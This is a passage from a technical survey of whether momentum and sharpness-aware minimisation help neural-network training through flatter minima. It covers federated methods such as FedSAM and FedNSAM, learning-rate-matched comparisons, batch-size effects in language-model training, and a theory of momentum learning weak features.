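over the workers, where w̄ is the average of their final parameters. It is 1 for the first pair of losses and 0.01 for the second. Despite its name, the flatness distance contains no curvature. Two quadratic bowls with minima at −1 and 1 also have a flatness distance of 1, and their average is exactly as flat as they are.

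A small distance doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Sun and Tao discuss FedInit, which shifts each worker's starting point away from or towards that worker's previous end point. On CIFAR-10, with no shift, the distance was 0.855 and test accuracy was 72.5%. A shift away reduced the distance to 0.760 and raised accuracy to 76.0%. An equal shift towards the previous end point also reduced the distance, to 0.815, but lowered accuracy to 67.5%.

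SAM has a further problem when each worker applies it separately, because a step that increases one worker's loss may decrease another's. Sun and Tao illustrate this with two workers whose losses are ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². At w = 0, the highest average loss is 0.58 if both workers must use the same displacement of at most 0.4, and 0.98 if each can choose its own within the same limit.

For a small SAM radius ρ, the difference between the two objectives is approximately

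ρ × (average length of the workers' gradients − length of their average gradient)

The difference is zero if all the gradients agree, and largest where large gradients cancel, which can happen at the minimum of the average loss. Local SAM therefore partly penalises disagreement between workers, even if the average loss is flat. This is not necessarily harmful, because both objectives in the example have their minimum at w = 0, and Foret and colleagues found that on a single machine SAM worked better when it used a separate displacement for each small group of examples.

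### When local SAM does worse than plain averaging

FedSAM, which Zhe Qu and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each worker's SGD steps with SAM steps. Several later papers report that it can do worse than FedAvg when the workers' data differ strongly. Researchers usually create such differences by dividing a standard image dataset among the workers, using a Dirichlet coefficient to set how uneven the split is. A coefficient of 0.1 gives each worker a very lopsided mix of categories, and 0.6 gives a moderately lopsided one.

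Liu and colleagues proposed a method called FedNSAM and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 100 workers, ten of them per round. Several of the same researchers ran nearly the same comparison for another method, FedMoSWA (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning with Highly Heterogeneous Data*). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dirichlet coefficient | FedAvg | FedSAM, FedNSAM paper | FedSAM, FedMoSWA paper |
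|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.8 | 40.2 | 40.1 |
| 0.3 | 52.5 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| 0.6 | 54.2 | 47.8 | 51.9 |

FedSAM did worse than plain averaging in every row. If mismatched landscapes are the cause, the gap should widen as the data become more uneven. It does in the last column, from 2.3 points to 5.7, but in the FedNSAM paper it stays at about six points. The FedMoSWA paper also gives 47.8% for the 0.6 setting in two other tables, and using that figure would remove most of the trend.

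The size of the deficit probably also depends on the SAM radius. The FedNSAM experiments used a default radius of 0.1, while Li and colleagues used 0.01 for FedSAM. In their experiments, FedSAM trailed FedAvg by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100 at a Dirichlet coefficient of 0.1. They also varied the radius for MoFedSAM, which adds global momentum to FedSAM. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.9% at a radius of 0.01 to 55.6% at 0.1 and to 10%, the level of guessing, at 0.5.

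Local SAM does not always do worse than FedAvg on very uneven data. In the FedMoSWA experiments with a pretrained vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, FedSAM reached 71.4% accuracy at a coefficient of 0.1, compared with 70.9% for FedAvg.

### Momentum and SAM together

MoFedSAM comes from the same 2022 paper as FedSAM. Each worker replaces gᵢ in the FedCM update with a SAM gradient, so FedAvg, FedCM, FedSAM and MoFedSAM cover all four combinations of momentum and SAM. Li and colleagues ran all four with the default local learning rate of 0.1. Since FedCM uses the normalised form, its effective learning rate roughly matches FedAvg's. The table shows test accuracy in per cent at a Dirichlet coefficient of 0.1.

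| Dataset | Neither (FedAvg) | Momentum (FedCM) | SAM (FedSAM) | Both (MoFedSAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.3 | 73.3 | 82.6 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.2 | 42.9 | 37.9 | 44.7 |

Adding SAM increased momentum's benefit from 2.2 points to 4.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100. If momentum helped by finding flatter minima, SAM should have reduced that benefit. On Fashion-MNIST, with a small fully connected network, momentum lowered accuracy with or without SAM.

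The FedNSAM paper makes a similar comparison with Nesterov momentum on CIFAR-100. At a coefficient of 0.1, momentum added 8.4 points to FedAvg and 15.7 to FedSAM. At 0.6, it added 6.0 and 13.2 points, respectively.

These results count against the simplest flatness explanation, but local SAM and momentum may still reinforce each other through flatness if local SAM flattens the average loss only after momentum pulls the workers together. Testing this would require measuring the sharpness of the averaged model in all four cases, and both ablations report only accuracy.

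Liu and colleagues did track sharpness for FedSAM and FedNSAM. With FedSAM, the averaged model became sharper and the flatness distance larger as the data became more uneven. FedNSAM had lower values of both, and reached 58.5% accuracy at a coefficient of 0.1. However, it changes two things at once. Write s for the server's latest move, which already includes momentum. A FedNSAM worker measures its gradient at

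wᵢ + λs − ρs/‖s‖

where λ = 0.85 and ρ = 0.1. The first shift looks ahead along the server's path, as Nesterov momentum does. The second goes back by a distance ρ, as a stand-in for SAM's uphill move. They lie on the same line and point in opposite directions, so whenever the server's move is longer than about 0.12, the worker measures its gradient further along the path, whereas the uphill move alone would take it backwards. FedNSAM's lower sharpness could come from the look-ahead, from using a common direction for every worker or from both.

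They prove upper bounds on the flatness distance for FedSAM and FedNSAM, but the terms that shrink most slowly with the number of rounds are the same in both bounds, so the theory doesn't settle the matter.

The paper's pictures of the loss surface are weak evidence against flatness as the main cause. Liu and colleagues judge that MoFedSAM still had difficulty flattening the average loss, yet its accuracy was 51.6%, more than 11 points above FedSAM's. A picture shows only a slice through the landscape, so it could miss a real difference in curvature.

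*Dynamic Regularized Sharpness Aware Minimization in Federated Learning* gives the clearest curvature figures. Its method, FedSMOO, steers the workers' SAM displacements towards a shared one and separately corrects their parameters. Sun and Tao report a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 177 for FedSAM and 107 for FedSMOO on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, correcting the displacements raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.6%. These results show that coordination between workers can accompany a flatter average model, but because FedSMOO does not use momentum, they do not show whether momentum provides that coordination.

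On CIFAR-100, FedSMOO beat MoFedSAM by 1.6 points at a coefficient of 0.1, the more uneven setting, and trailed it by 0.5 points at 0.6. Such rankings can easily change with the experimental setup. FedSMOO scored 46.5% at 0.1 in that comparison but 29.9% in Li and colleagues' experiments, which used a different network and fewer rounds.

### Two methods from 2025

FedMoSWA combines momentum with a procedure described as weight averaging. Within each round, the local learning rate falls to a tenth of its starting value, and the server then moves the global model towards the workers' average. In the recommended setting, the server moves the model past that average, to 1.5 times the distance. A true running average of old and new models would stop short of it, so this step behaves more like a higher server learning rate.

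The momentum part replaces each worker's gradient gᵢ with gᵢ − cᵢ + m, where cᵢ is that worker's recent average gradient and m is the server's running average of the cᵢ across workers. The correction therefore replaces the worker's own average direction with the one shared by all workers. An older method, SCAFFOLD, uses the same correction but updates the server's average more slowly when few workers take part.

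On CIFAR-100 at a coefficient of 0.6, FedAvg scored 54.2%, the weight-averaging part alone 59.8%, the momentum part alone 65.9% and the full method 67.9%. SCAFFOLD scored 54.1%, so how the server updates its record seems to matter a lot. In another test, where all ten workers took part in every round, the momentum part led SCAFFOLD by only 2.6 points. Much of its advantage in the first test may therefore come from avoiding out-of-date records, which has no obvious connection with smoothness. The evidence for flatness is again a set of loss-surface pictures.

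Liu and colleagues also prove that FedMoSWA has a smaller stability bound than the same method without momentum. Momentum removes a factor of 1 + (2 + 1/(KT))^(K−1)/T from one of the bound's three terms, where K is the number of local steps and T is the number of rounds, but the other two terms keep it. With the 50 local steps and 1,000 rounds used in the experiments, this factor is over 500 billion, so the bound is far too large to predict anything about the trained networks.

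The other method, FedWMSAM, comes from a different group, Li and colleagues, who designed it to address two problems they identify in combining momentum with SAM. The first, which they call curvature misalignment, is the mismatch between the workers' uphill directions and that of the average loss. The second is late oscillation. Global momentum carries forward directions from earlier rounds, and near the end of training, when smaller corrections matter more, these old directions can push the model past where it should stop.

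FedWMSAM uses the global momentum to project where the model is heading, and computes each worker's SAM direction from the difference between that projected point and the worker's current position. This avoids SAM's second gradient calculation. FedWMSAM also raises the weight α on fresh gradients as the workers' directions align with the global one, so momentum dominates early in training and fades later.

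The number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy fits this account. FedAvg took 254 rounds to reach 70%, while FedCM, MoFedSAM and FedWMSAM each took 97. To reach 76%, FedCM needed another 329 rounds, MoFedSAM 158 and FedWMSAM 144. Momentum provided the early speed, and SAM helped only later. On CIFAR-10 at a coefficient of 0.1, FedWMSAM finished at 76.6%, against 72.3% for FedCM. But slow late progress is only indirect evidence of oscillation, and the main experiments measure accuracy, not curvature.

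None of these methods isolates momentum's effect on smoothness. FedNSAM comes closest, but its sharpness comparison changes the SAM direction along with the momentum.

### A larger gap with a better test result

Zeng and colleagues approach server momentum from another direction, with an analysis they call Libra. It follows the excess risk, which is the expected loss on new data minus the lowest achievable training loss. This splits into two parts:

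excess risk = generalisation gap + optimisation error

The optimisation error is the training loss still left to remove. The gap depends partly on algorithmic stability, here the average squared distance D between models trained on datasets that differ in one example. With G for the squared length of the training gradient, the bound is

excess risk ≤ ((L + γ)/2) × D + (1/(2γ) + C) × G

where L is the smoothness constant and γ can be any positive number. The constant C assumes that a small gradient means the training loss is close to its minimum, which excludes flat stretches and saddle points far above it.

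As training continues, D tends to grow and G tends to shrink. Their sum is lowest at some point during training, and the model overfits if training continues past it. More local steps speed up both changes. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap reached 0.2 after about 150 rounds with 20 local steps per round, and after about 300 rounds with 10.

Server momentum likewise speeds up optimisation but makes the models drift apart faster. Zeng and colleagues conclude that some momentum factor β always gives a smaller bound on the excess risk than no momentum, but their printed formula does not support this. Momentum multiplies a quantity in the optimisation terms by 1 − βᵀ and one in the stability term by (1 + β)ᵀ. At β = 0.9 and T = 500, the number of rounds in their experiments, the first factor is below 1 by about 10⁻²³ and the second is about 10¹³⁹. Read literally, the formula therefore predicts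 that momentum barely helps optimisation and does enormous harm to stability.

The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, larger values of β widened the generalisation gap, yet server momentum typically gave higher test accuracy than plain averaging. The same happened in most of the CIFAR-100 runs.

A theorem that momentum reduces stability is compatible with better results on new data, because the test loss falls whenever momentum lowers the training loss by more than it widens the gap between training and test loss. The improvement does not require a change in smoothness, since L in the bound is the same with and without momentum.

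Even the excess risk does not determine accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 runs, it was lowest at β = 0.1, but test accuracy was highest at β = 0.7. Zeng and colleagues offer calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right, as a possible explanation. A network that becomes overconfident can have a higher loss while labelling more images correctly.

The gain also depends on the server getting a reliable average from the workers. In the FedNSAM paper's CIFAR-100 experiments at a coefficient of 0.6, server momentum (FedAvgM) raised accuracy from 54.3% to 60.9% with ten workers per round, but lowered it from 51.5% to 46.6% with five and from 51.6% to 15.7% with two. A likely reason is that two workers' data represent the whole dataset poorly, and momentum carries the resulting errors into later rounds.

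### Language models

Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model, across 100 workers to classify news articles. Server momentum did not significantly improve test accuracy. They suggest that faster optimisation helps little when a model has already learned most of what the task requires.

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains language models from scratch. Groups of machines train separate copies of the model for many steps before combining them. Each copy uses AdamW as its inner optimiser, and an outer optimiser applies Nesterov momentum to the average of the copies' changes. Zeng and colleagues note that DiLoCo has the same overall structure as the methods they analyse, but their theory assumes that each copy is trained with plain SGD.

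The implicit penalty on large gradients does not carry over to either level of DiLoCo. Cattaneo and Shigida found that, at AdamW's usual settings, the inner optimiser's memory of past gradients favours larger gradients. The outer momentum accumulates parameter changes that each cover many steps, whereas the penalty's derivation assumes that the parameters move only slightly between successive gradients.

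## Whether momentum still helps when learning rates are matched

Momentum with β = 0.9 makes steps up to ten times as long, so a momentum run may beat plain SGD at the same learning rate only because its steps are longer. When the effective learning rates are matched, the two methods behave almost identically if steps are small and gradients are noisy. With long steps and large batches, momentum still performs better because plain SGD becomes unstable first.

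### Why an untuned comparison misleads

On the loss ½w², starting at w = 1, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 ends 0.37 from the minimum after 100 full-batch steps. Heavy-ball momentum with the same learning rate and β = 0.9 ends about 0.003 away, more than 100 times closer, because that learning rate is too low for plain gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.1, which matches the momentum run's effective rate, plain gradient descent ends 0.00003 away, about 100 times closer than momentum.

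Matching learning rates can also put plain SGD at an unfair disadvantage. If a researcher picks the best learning rate for momentum and gives plain SGD the same effective rate, plain SGD may do badly only because its own best rate is lower. Matching tests what momentum adds at a given step size, whereas tuning each method separately tests whether momentum is worth using at all.

Comparisons can also measure training speed, final training loss or performance on new data, and momentum can improve one of these without improving the others.

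### Small steps and noisy gradients

Wang and colleagues give the main theoretical result for matched rates. Write h for the effective learning rate, H for the Hessian and C for the covariance matrix of the gradient noise. For small h, the expected change in the loss over one plain SGD step is approximately

−h‖∇f‖² + ½h² tr(HC) + ½h² ∇fᵀH∇f

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the loss that noise adds, and the third is the loss from overshooting in curved directions.

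Over 1/h steps, the first term can add up to a fixed amount, while the third adds up to an amount proportional to h, which vanishes as h shrinks. The noise term would vanish too, unless the noise grows as the learning rate falls. The noise does grow this way when researchers reduce the batch size in proportion to the learning rate, and the theorem allows for it.

The first theorem covers a number of steps proportional to 1/h. It shows that the average value of any sufficiently smooth measurement, such as the test loss of a smooth network, differs between the two methods by at most a constant times √(h/(1−β)). This result concerns the distribution of possible outcomes, so two individual runs can still end in different places.

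The second theorem covers a number of steps proportional to 1/h², long enough for training to reach a connected set of minima and drift along it. With h = 0.01, that is a multiple of 10,000 steps, compared with a multiple of 100 for the first theorem. Earlier work found that, under certain conditions, gradient noise makes plain SGD drift towards flatter minima. Wang and colleagues prove that SGD with momentum drifts in the same way in the limit of small h.

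This is direct theoretical evidence that momentum has no flattening effect of its own when learning rates are small. It also agrees with the calculation of the hidden penalty, where the part that acts on gradient noise depends only on the effective learning rate.

The first theorem's bound shrinks slowly as h decreases. At β = 0.9, √(h/(1−β)) is 1 for h = 0.1 and still 0.1 for h = 0.001, and the constant in front of it is unknown. Neither theorem therefore guarantees anything at the large learning rates where full-batch training reaches the edge of stability. β also has to stay well below 1, because if 1 − β shrinks in proportion to h, past gradients affect the updates for as long as the shorter horizon lasts, and the two methods no longer have the same limit.

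Both theorems assume a smooth loss, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks, and the second also assumes that the minima form a smooth surface. The theorems do not strictly cover test accuracy either, because it jumps whenever a predicted label changes. The analysis does not extend to Adam.

### Tests on images and language

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They found the best learning rate for heavy-ball momentum with β = 0.9, then ran plain SGD at ten times that rate. With batches of 1,024 images, plain SGD performed about as well as momentum. With larger batches, for which the best learning rate was also larger, momentum did significantly better.

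They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on five classification tasks with 512 examples per class. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and SST-5), decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MNLI) and sort questions by type (TREC). Batches contained two, four or eight examples, and they gave each method the settings that did best on separate development data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with and without a written prompt added to each example.

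| Task | Plain SGD | Momentum | Plain SGD, prompt | Momentum, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| SST-5 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| SNLI | 87.7 | 88.4 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| TREC | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| MNLI | 84.0 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 |

The largest difference was on SNLI, where momentum was 0.7 points better without the prompt and 0.6 points worse with it. Results varied by similar amounts between random subsets of the data. Without the prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 15 to 46 points, so there was plenty of room for a difference between optimisers to appear. In separate runs with matched effective rates (0.001 with momentum and 0.01 without), the two methods also stayed close throughout training.

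Momentum did help in a third experiment. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum, using batches of 512 and the same effective learning rate. Test accuracy was 92.68% with momentum and 89.35% without.

To find the cause, they used SVAG, a technique that increases gradient noise while shortening the steps. One version replaces each batch gradient with a combination of two, approximately −0.82g₁ + 1.82g₂. The weights sum to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, but the noise variance is four times as large. It then divides the learning rate by four and takes four times as many steps. Over the whole run, the effect of noise stays about the same, while the loss from overshooting falls to a quarter.

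With this change, plain SGD reached 91.96% and momentum 91.94%. Momentum's lead disappeared when overshooting was reduced, which suggests that momentum had mainly been protecting the run from long steps in curved directions. If it had been helping by cancelling noise, the lead should have remained, since the noise was still there.

The original 3.3-point gap may overstate momentum's value, because the learning rate was the best one for momentum and plain SGD might have done better at a lower one. But momentum's original 92.68% was higher than either method achieved with the shorter steps, so long steps that remain stable may improve accuracy somewhat. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a different implicit regularisation. There are no sharpness measurements to show whether flatness was involved.

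### When the training losses separate

Fu and colleagues studied training speed over a wide range of matched learning rates. They trained a VGG-13 classifier on CIFAR-10 with constant learning rates and momentum factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and recorded the training loss after 200 passes through the data.

With batches of 1,024, the three methods reached almost the same training loss at low effective learning rates. Above a threshold, the run without momentum fell behind first, then the run with β = 0.5. At matched rates, momentum therefore either made no difference or helped. The same pattern appeared in other image classifiers and in a transformer trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, though the threshold varied widely. Momentum mattered most for a vision transformer and for a VGG network without batch normalisation.

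Momentum's advantage similarly grew with batch size. Fu and colleagues scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so that each pass through the data moved the weights about the same distance. Reducing the batch size had much the same effect as adding momentum, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about when momentum was useful.

The sharpness measurements come from a small network trained with full batches on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At an effective learning rate of 0.01, the losses with and without momentum stayed close. At 0.1, when the sharpness under plain gradient descent passed the stability limit of 20, the curvature along its updates jumped and its training slowed.

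Fu and colleagues call this abrupt sharpening, although the sharpness had been rising gradually. The sudden change is in the direction of the updates. On a quadratic loss, the gradient in steep directions shrinks quickly while training is stable, so the updates mostly follow flat directions. Once the largest curvature passes the limit, the gradient along the steepest direction grows with every step and soon dominates the update.

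With β = 0.9, the stability limit at the same effective rate is 380, and the momentum run avoided the jump. At a higher rate, both runs jumped, but the momentum run did so much later. Nesterov momentum reached the jump earlier than heavy-ball momentum and trained more slowly, as expected from its lower stability limit.

This supports the view that momentum speeds up training by letting it continue through sharper regions, but gives no reason to expect a smaller generalisation gap.

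### Rivers and valleys

Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, analyse a landscape shaped like a steep valley with a gently sloping river at the bottom. Long-term progress comes from moving along the river, while the valley walls limit the learning rate. Their simplest example is the loss

f(x, y) = ½γx² − y

where the river runs along x = 0 and the walls have curvature γ. With γ = 20, plain gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate of 0.1. Each step moves y by the learning rate, so 1,000 steps cover at most 100 units.

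Momentum with β = 0.9 and an effective rate of 0.1 soon settles at the same speed along the river as plain gradient descent at that rate. But it stays stable up to an effective rate of 1.9, at which 1,000 steps cover almost 1,900 units. Momentum damps the bouncing between the walls, and the acceleration comes from the longer steps this allows.

Lu and colleagues prove that the same holds approximately for full-batch training along a river that bends slowly. The largest tolerable effective learning rate grows by a factor of about (1+β)/(1−β), and speed along the river depends mainly on that rate. Strong momentum can fail where the river bends, because the old gradients are out of date. On a test function with a winding river, the gain at β = 0.9 was about 13-fold instead of the 19-fold given by the formula, and training with β = 0.999 did not converge at any learning rate.

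They then trained a language model with about 20 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, using batches of 32. The learning rates in the table are for the normalised form of momentum, so they equal the effective rates.

| β | Training loss, rate 0.1 | Validation loss, rate 0.1 | Training loss, rate 1 | Validation loss, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.867 | 2.066 | Diverged | Diverged |
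| 0.9 | 1.843 | 2.065 | 1.594 | 1.781 |
| 0.95 | 1.840 | 2.073 | 1.602 | 1.783 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, momentum slightly lowered the final training loss but did not improve the loss on held-out text. At a learning rate of 1, plain SGD failed, while momentum made both losses much lower.

The improvement from 2.066 to 1.781 is not a fair estimate of what momentum adds, because plain SGD can also use learning rates above 0.1. The curve that Lu and colleagues fitted to their stability tests gives a learning-rate limit of about 0.67 for plain SGD and about 3.1 for momentum with β = 0.9, an increase by a factor of about 4.6, far short of 19. A fair comparison would use the best plain SGD run below 0.67 and the best momentum run.

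Varying β₁, Adam's factor for averaging past gradients, had a similar effect. At a learning rate of 0.0001, β₁ hardly mattered. At 0.0006 and 0.0008, runs with β₁ of 0.9 or 0.95 were more stable and reached lower training and validation losses than runs with β₁ = 0.

### Why the gain depends on batch size

Gradient noise may account for much of the shortfall. Everett and Paquette (2026), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, derive an exact stability limit for a linear model with squared error. If each example has d independent, normally distributed inputs and each batch has B examples, the largest stable effective rate is given by

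1/h_max = (d+1)/(2B) + (1−β)/(2(1+β))

The first term comes from noise and does not depend on β. The second comes from curvature, and momentum shrinks it. With d = 1,000 and B = 10, the noise term dominates, and raising β from 0 to 0.9 increases the limit by 1%, from 0.0198 to 0.0200. With B = 100,000, the same change raises the limit from 1.98 to 31.9.

Momentum allows longer steps mainly when batches are large enough that curvature, rather than noise, limits the step size, as in the one-parameter formula of Andreyev and colleagues.

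The model of Everett and Paquette also covers inputs that appear in only some examples, like rare words in a text. The parameters for common words limit the learning rate for all parameters, which slows learning about rare words. Momentum eases that limit at large batch sizes and so raises the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps in proportion.

Fewer steps do not always mean less computation, because each step may use a larger batch. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) gives a theoretical bound for SGD with momentum that allows batches (1−β)/(1+β) times as large but requires (1+β)/(1−β) times as many steps. At β = 0.9, batches are a nineteenth of the size and there are 19 times as many steps, so the bound shows no saving in the total number of gradients.

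### Language models with very small batches

If momentum is useful mainly for large batches, plain SGD should become competitive as batches shrink. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 on a model with 30 million active parameters. They tuned four optimisers, plain SGD and three more elaborate ones, separately at each size. All four reached similar validation losses at a batch size of one, and the differences widened as the batches grew.

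They explain this with the loss x + 10y², which slopes gently in one direction and curves steeply in the other. For the same amount of computation, a large batch allows only a few steps, so each must be long, and plain SGD oscillates in the steep direction. A small batch allows many short steps that do not overshoot, so there is little oscillation for momentum to damp.

The pattern broadly held in larger models. With a batch size of one, plain SGD matched a standard AdamW setup on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, although Marek and colleagues had not tuned the AdamW baseline's learning rate. When they tuned both optimisers on a 124-million-parameter model, plain SGD did slightly worse than AdamW. Training with batches of one or two also used the hardware 30–70% less efficiently.

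These results show that a language model can train well without momentum. They do not isolate momentum's effect, because AdamW also rescales each parameter's step. The models saw their training text only once, so memorising it would have helped little, and lower validation loss mostly reflects faster learning rather than a smaller generalisation gap.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, included SGD runs with and without momentum. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum factor, and report that momentum became crucial as batches grew. The table gives the best validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The best SGD runs all used momentum of 0.95 or 0.98.

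| Batch size | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30.76 | 28.77 |
| 256 | 33.08 | 28.20 |
| 1,024 | 65.94 | 29.36 |

Momentum may have appeared crucial partly because it increased the effective step size. The best SGD run at batch size 64 used a learning rate of 0.5 and β = 0.98, which gives an effective learning rate of 25 in the heavy-ball form. If the runs without momentum used the same grid of learning rates, as the description suggests, none of them came close to that rate. Runs with the largest batches also had only about 2,500 steps, compared with about 40,000 for the smallest.

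Momentum did not fix SGD's poor performance at the largest batch size. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) suggests a similar limit for a 130-million-parameter model trained with batches of half a million tokens. Its best SGD run used effective learning rates 100 to 10,000 times smaller than Adam's, and training diverged at higher rates.

Srećković and colleagues also measured curvature along the updates. SGD's was high with large batches and close to Adam's with small ones. They conclude that low curvature accompanies successful training but does not explain it. The measurements compare SGD with Adam, so they cannot show what momentum itself does to curvature.

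### Results by batch size and learning rate

The table collects the comparisons of SGD with and without momentum, including those by Ghosh and colleagues and by Andreyev and colleagues. All used matched effective learning rates except the RoBERTa runs, which tuned each method separately. No experiment reports both sharpness and results on new data, so none can show that momentum improved accuracy by leading training to a flatter region.

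| Batch size | Effective learning rate | Experiment | Did momentum improve results on new data? | Sharpness measured in the same runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (2–8) | Small | RoBERTa fine-tuning (Wang and colleagues) | No clear difference in accuracy | No |
| Small (32) | Small (0.1) | TinyStories (Lu and colleagues) | No, validation loss about equal | No |
| Small (32) | Large (1) | TinyStories (Lu and colleagues) | Yes, plain SGD diverged | No |
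| Small (4) | At the stability limit (0.01) | CIFAR-10 (Andreyev and colleagues) | Not reported | Yes, about equal |
| Medium (1,024) | Best for momentum | ImageNet (Wang and colleagues) | No, about equal | No |
| Large (above 1,024) | Best for momentum, larger | ImageNet (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Large for CIFAR-10 (512) | Reduced, with added noise | CIFAR-10 (Wang and colleagues) | No, 91.94% against 91.96% | No |
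| Large for CIFAR-10 (512) | Large | CIFAR-10 (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, 92.68% against 89.35% | No |
| Large for CIFAR-10 (640) | 0.1 | CIFAR-10 (Ghosh and colleagues) | Yes, between β = 0.3 and β = 0.8 | No |
| Full batch (5,000) | Small (0.01) | CIFAR-10 subset (Fu and colleagues) | Not reported; training loss about equal | Yes |
| Full batch (5,000) | Large (0.1) | CIFAR-10 subset (Fu and colleagues) | Not reported; training loss lower | Yes |

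## Explanations of momentum's benefit that do not rely on smoothness

Many parameter settings can fit the same training data perfectly, and momentum may lead to one that works better on new data for reasons unrelated to curvature. Andreyev and colleagues, summarising this literature in 2026, describe mixed results, with momentum changing the solution in some models but not in others.

### Full-batch training on images

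Momentum may help by averaging out gradient noise. Jelassi and Li showed that this cannot fully explain its benefit by training a VGG-19 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with full batches, which have no such noise. They switched off batch normalisation and data augmentation, tuned training with and without momentum separately for test accuracy, and trained until the network fitted every training image. Momentum still raised test accuracy, and by more than it did with batches of 128, but it made no difference with very small batches.

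They then shuffled the red, green and blue channels in a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training and test images to make them harder to classify. Objects in these images kept their shapes but had the wrong colours. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for full-batch training. The last row follows from the other two.

| Test images | Without momentum | With momentum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.3 | 79.5 | 11.1 |
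| Shuffled colours | 34.8 | 53.3 | 18.5 |
| Normal colours | 72.1 | 82.4 | 10.3 |

Momentum helped most on the shuffled images, but about five-sixths of the overall gain came from the normal images because there are many more of them. Training time may also have contributed. In full-batch training, each pass through the data is a single step, so 300 passes give only 300 steps. In the full-batch experiments by Geiping and colleagues, a schedule with ten times as many steps raised accuracy by 12 points.

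Momentum's benefit on shuffled images disappeared with batches of 128. Batch normalisation and augmentation removed most of its benefit on the original images, leaving a slight gain with large batches. In a ResNet-18 with both techniques, Jelassi and Li report 95.31% with momentum and 94.75% without. They suspect the two techniques explain why Leclerc and Madry could match momentum just by raising plain SGD's learning rate.

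### Data on which momentum does not help

Jelassi and Li also trained networks on 500 data points drawn from a normal distribution. A "teacher" model, either linear or a small network with random weights, supplied the labels, and "student" networks learned to reproduce them. Across 20 combinations of teacher and student, full-batch momentum changed test accuracy by less than one point in 18. In the other two, the paper lists momentum as 1.1 and 2.3 points worse, but the ratios in the conference slides show it as slightly better.

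Jelassi and Li conclude that momentum's benefit depends on the structure of the data. If momentum always led to flatter minima and flatter minima were always better, momentum should also have helped in the cases where it did not. They did not measure sharpness, so it is unclear which assumption is wrong.

### How old gradients help with weak examples

To explain the difference, Jelassi and Li built a classification problem in which all the examples share a feature, but it is weak in a few of them. For instance, a car's wheels may be obvious in a photograph taken from one angle and barely visible from another.

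Each example has a label y, either 1 or −1, and consists of several patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch is the feature, a fixed direction multiplied by y and by a strength. The strength is p in most examples and q in a small fraction μ, the weak examples. The other patches contain random noise with no component along the feature. Ignoring logarithmic factors, d = 10,000 gives p ≈ 10, q ≈ 0.1 and noise patches of length 0.9, so each noise patch in a weak example is about nine times as large as the feature.

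The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies its weights by each patch, cubes the results and adds them up. If c is the component of a unit's weights along the feature, each example pushes c upwards by an amount proportional to

strength³ × c² × 1/(1 + e^(yF))

where F is the network's output. The last factor approaches zero once the network labels the example correctly with high confidence. Until then, with d = 10,000, a strong example pushes a million times as hard as a weak one.

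Plain gradient descent goes through three stages:

1. The strong examples dominate the gradient, and c grows to about 1/p, or 0.1. The network now labels them confidently.
2. Their gradients fade, which leaves mainly the gradients from the weak examples. The feature in a weak example contributes only (qc)³, about one millionth, to a unit's output.
3. Noise therefore dominates the remaining gradients. The weights align with the particular noise in each weak training example until the network labels those examples correctly too.

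The network has memorised the weak training examples. This does not help it label new weak examples, because their noise is different, but it still labels new strong examples correctly.

With momentum, the first stage is the same. But when the strong examples' gradients fade, the running average still contains many earlier gradients that point along the feature. These keep increasing c for roughly another 1/(1−β) steps, multiplying c by about 1/√(1−β). It reaches about 1/q, which is large enough for the network to recognise the feature in weak examples. All the gradients then become small before the weights can fit the noise.

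Jelassi and Li prove that gradient descent reaches a very low training error with high probability, both with and without momentum. Without momentum, the test error is at least of order μ, up to logarithmic factors, while the test error with momentum is far smaller. They use the normalised form of momentum, and their result for plain gradient descent holds at every learning rate up to a ceiling of the same order as the rate used with momentum. Within that range, a higher effective learning rate therefore cannot replace momentum.

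### How far the theorem is from practice

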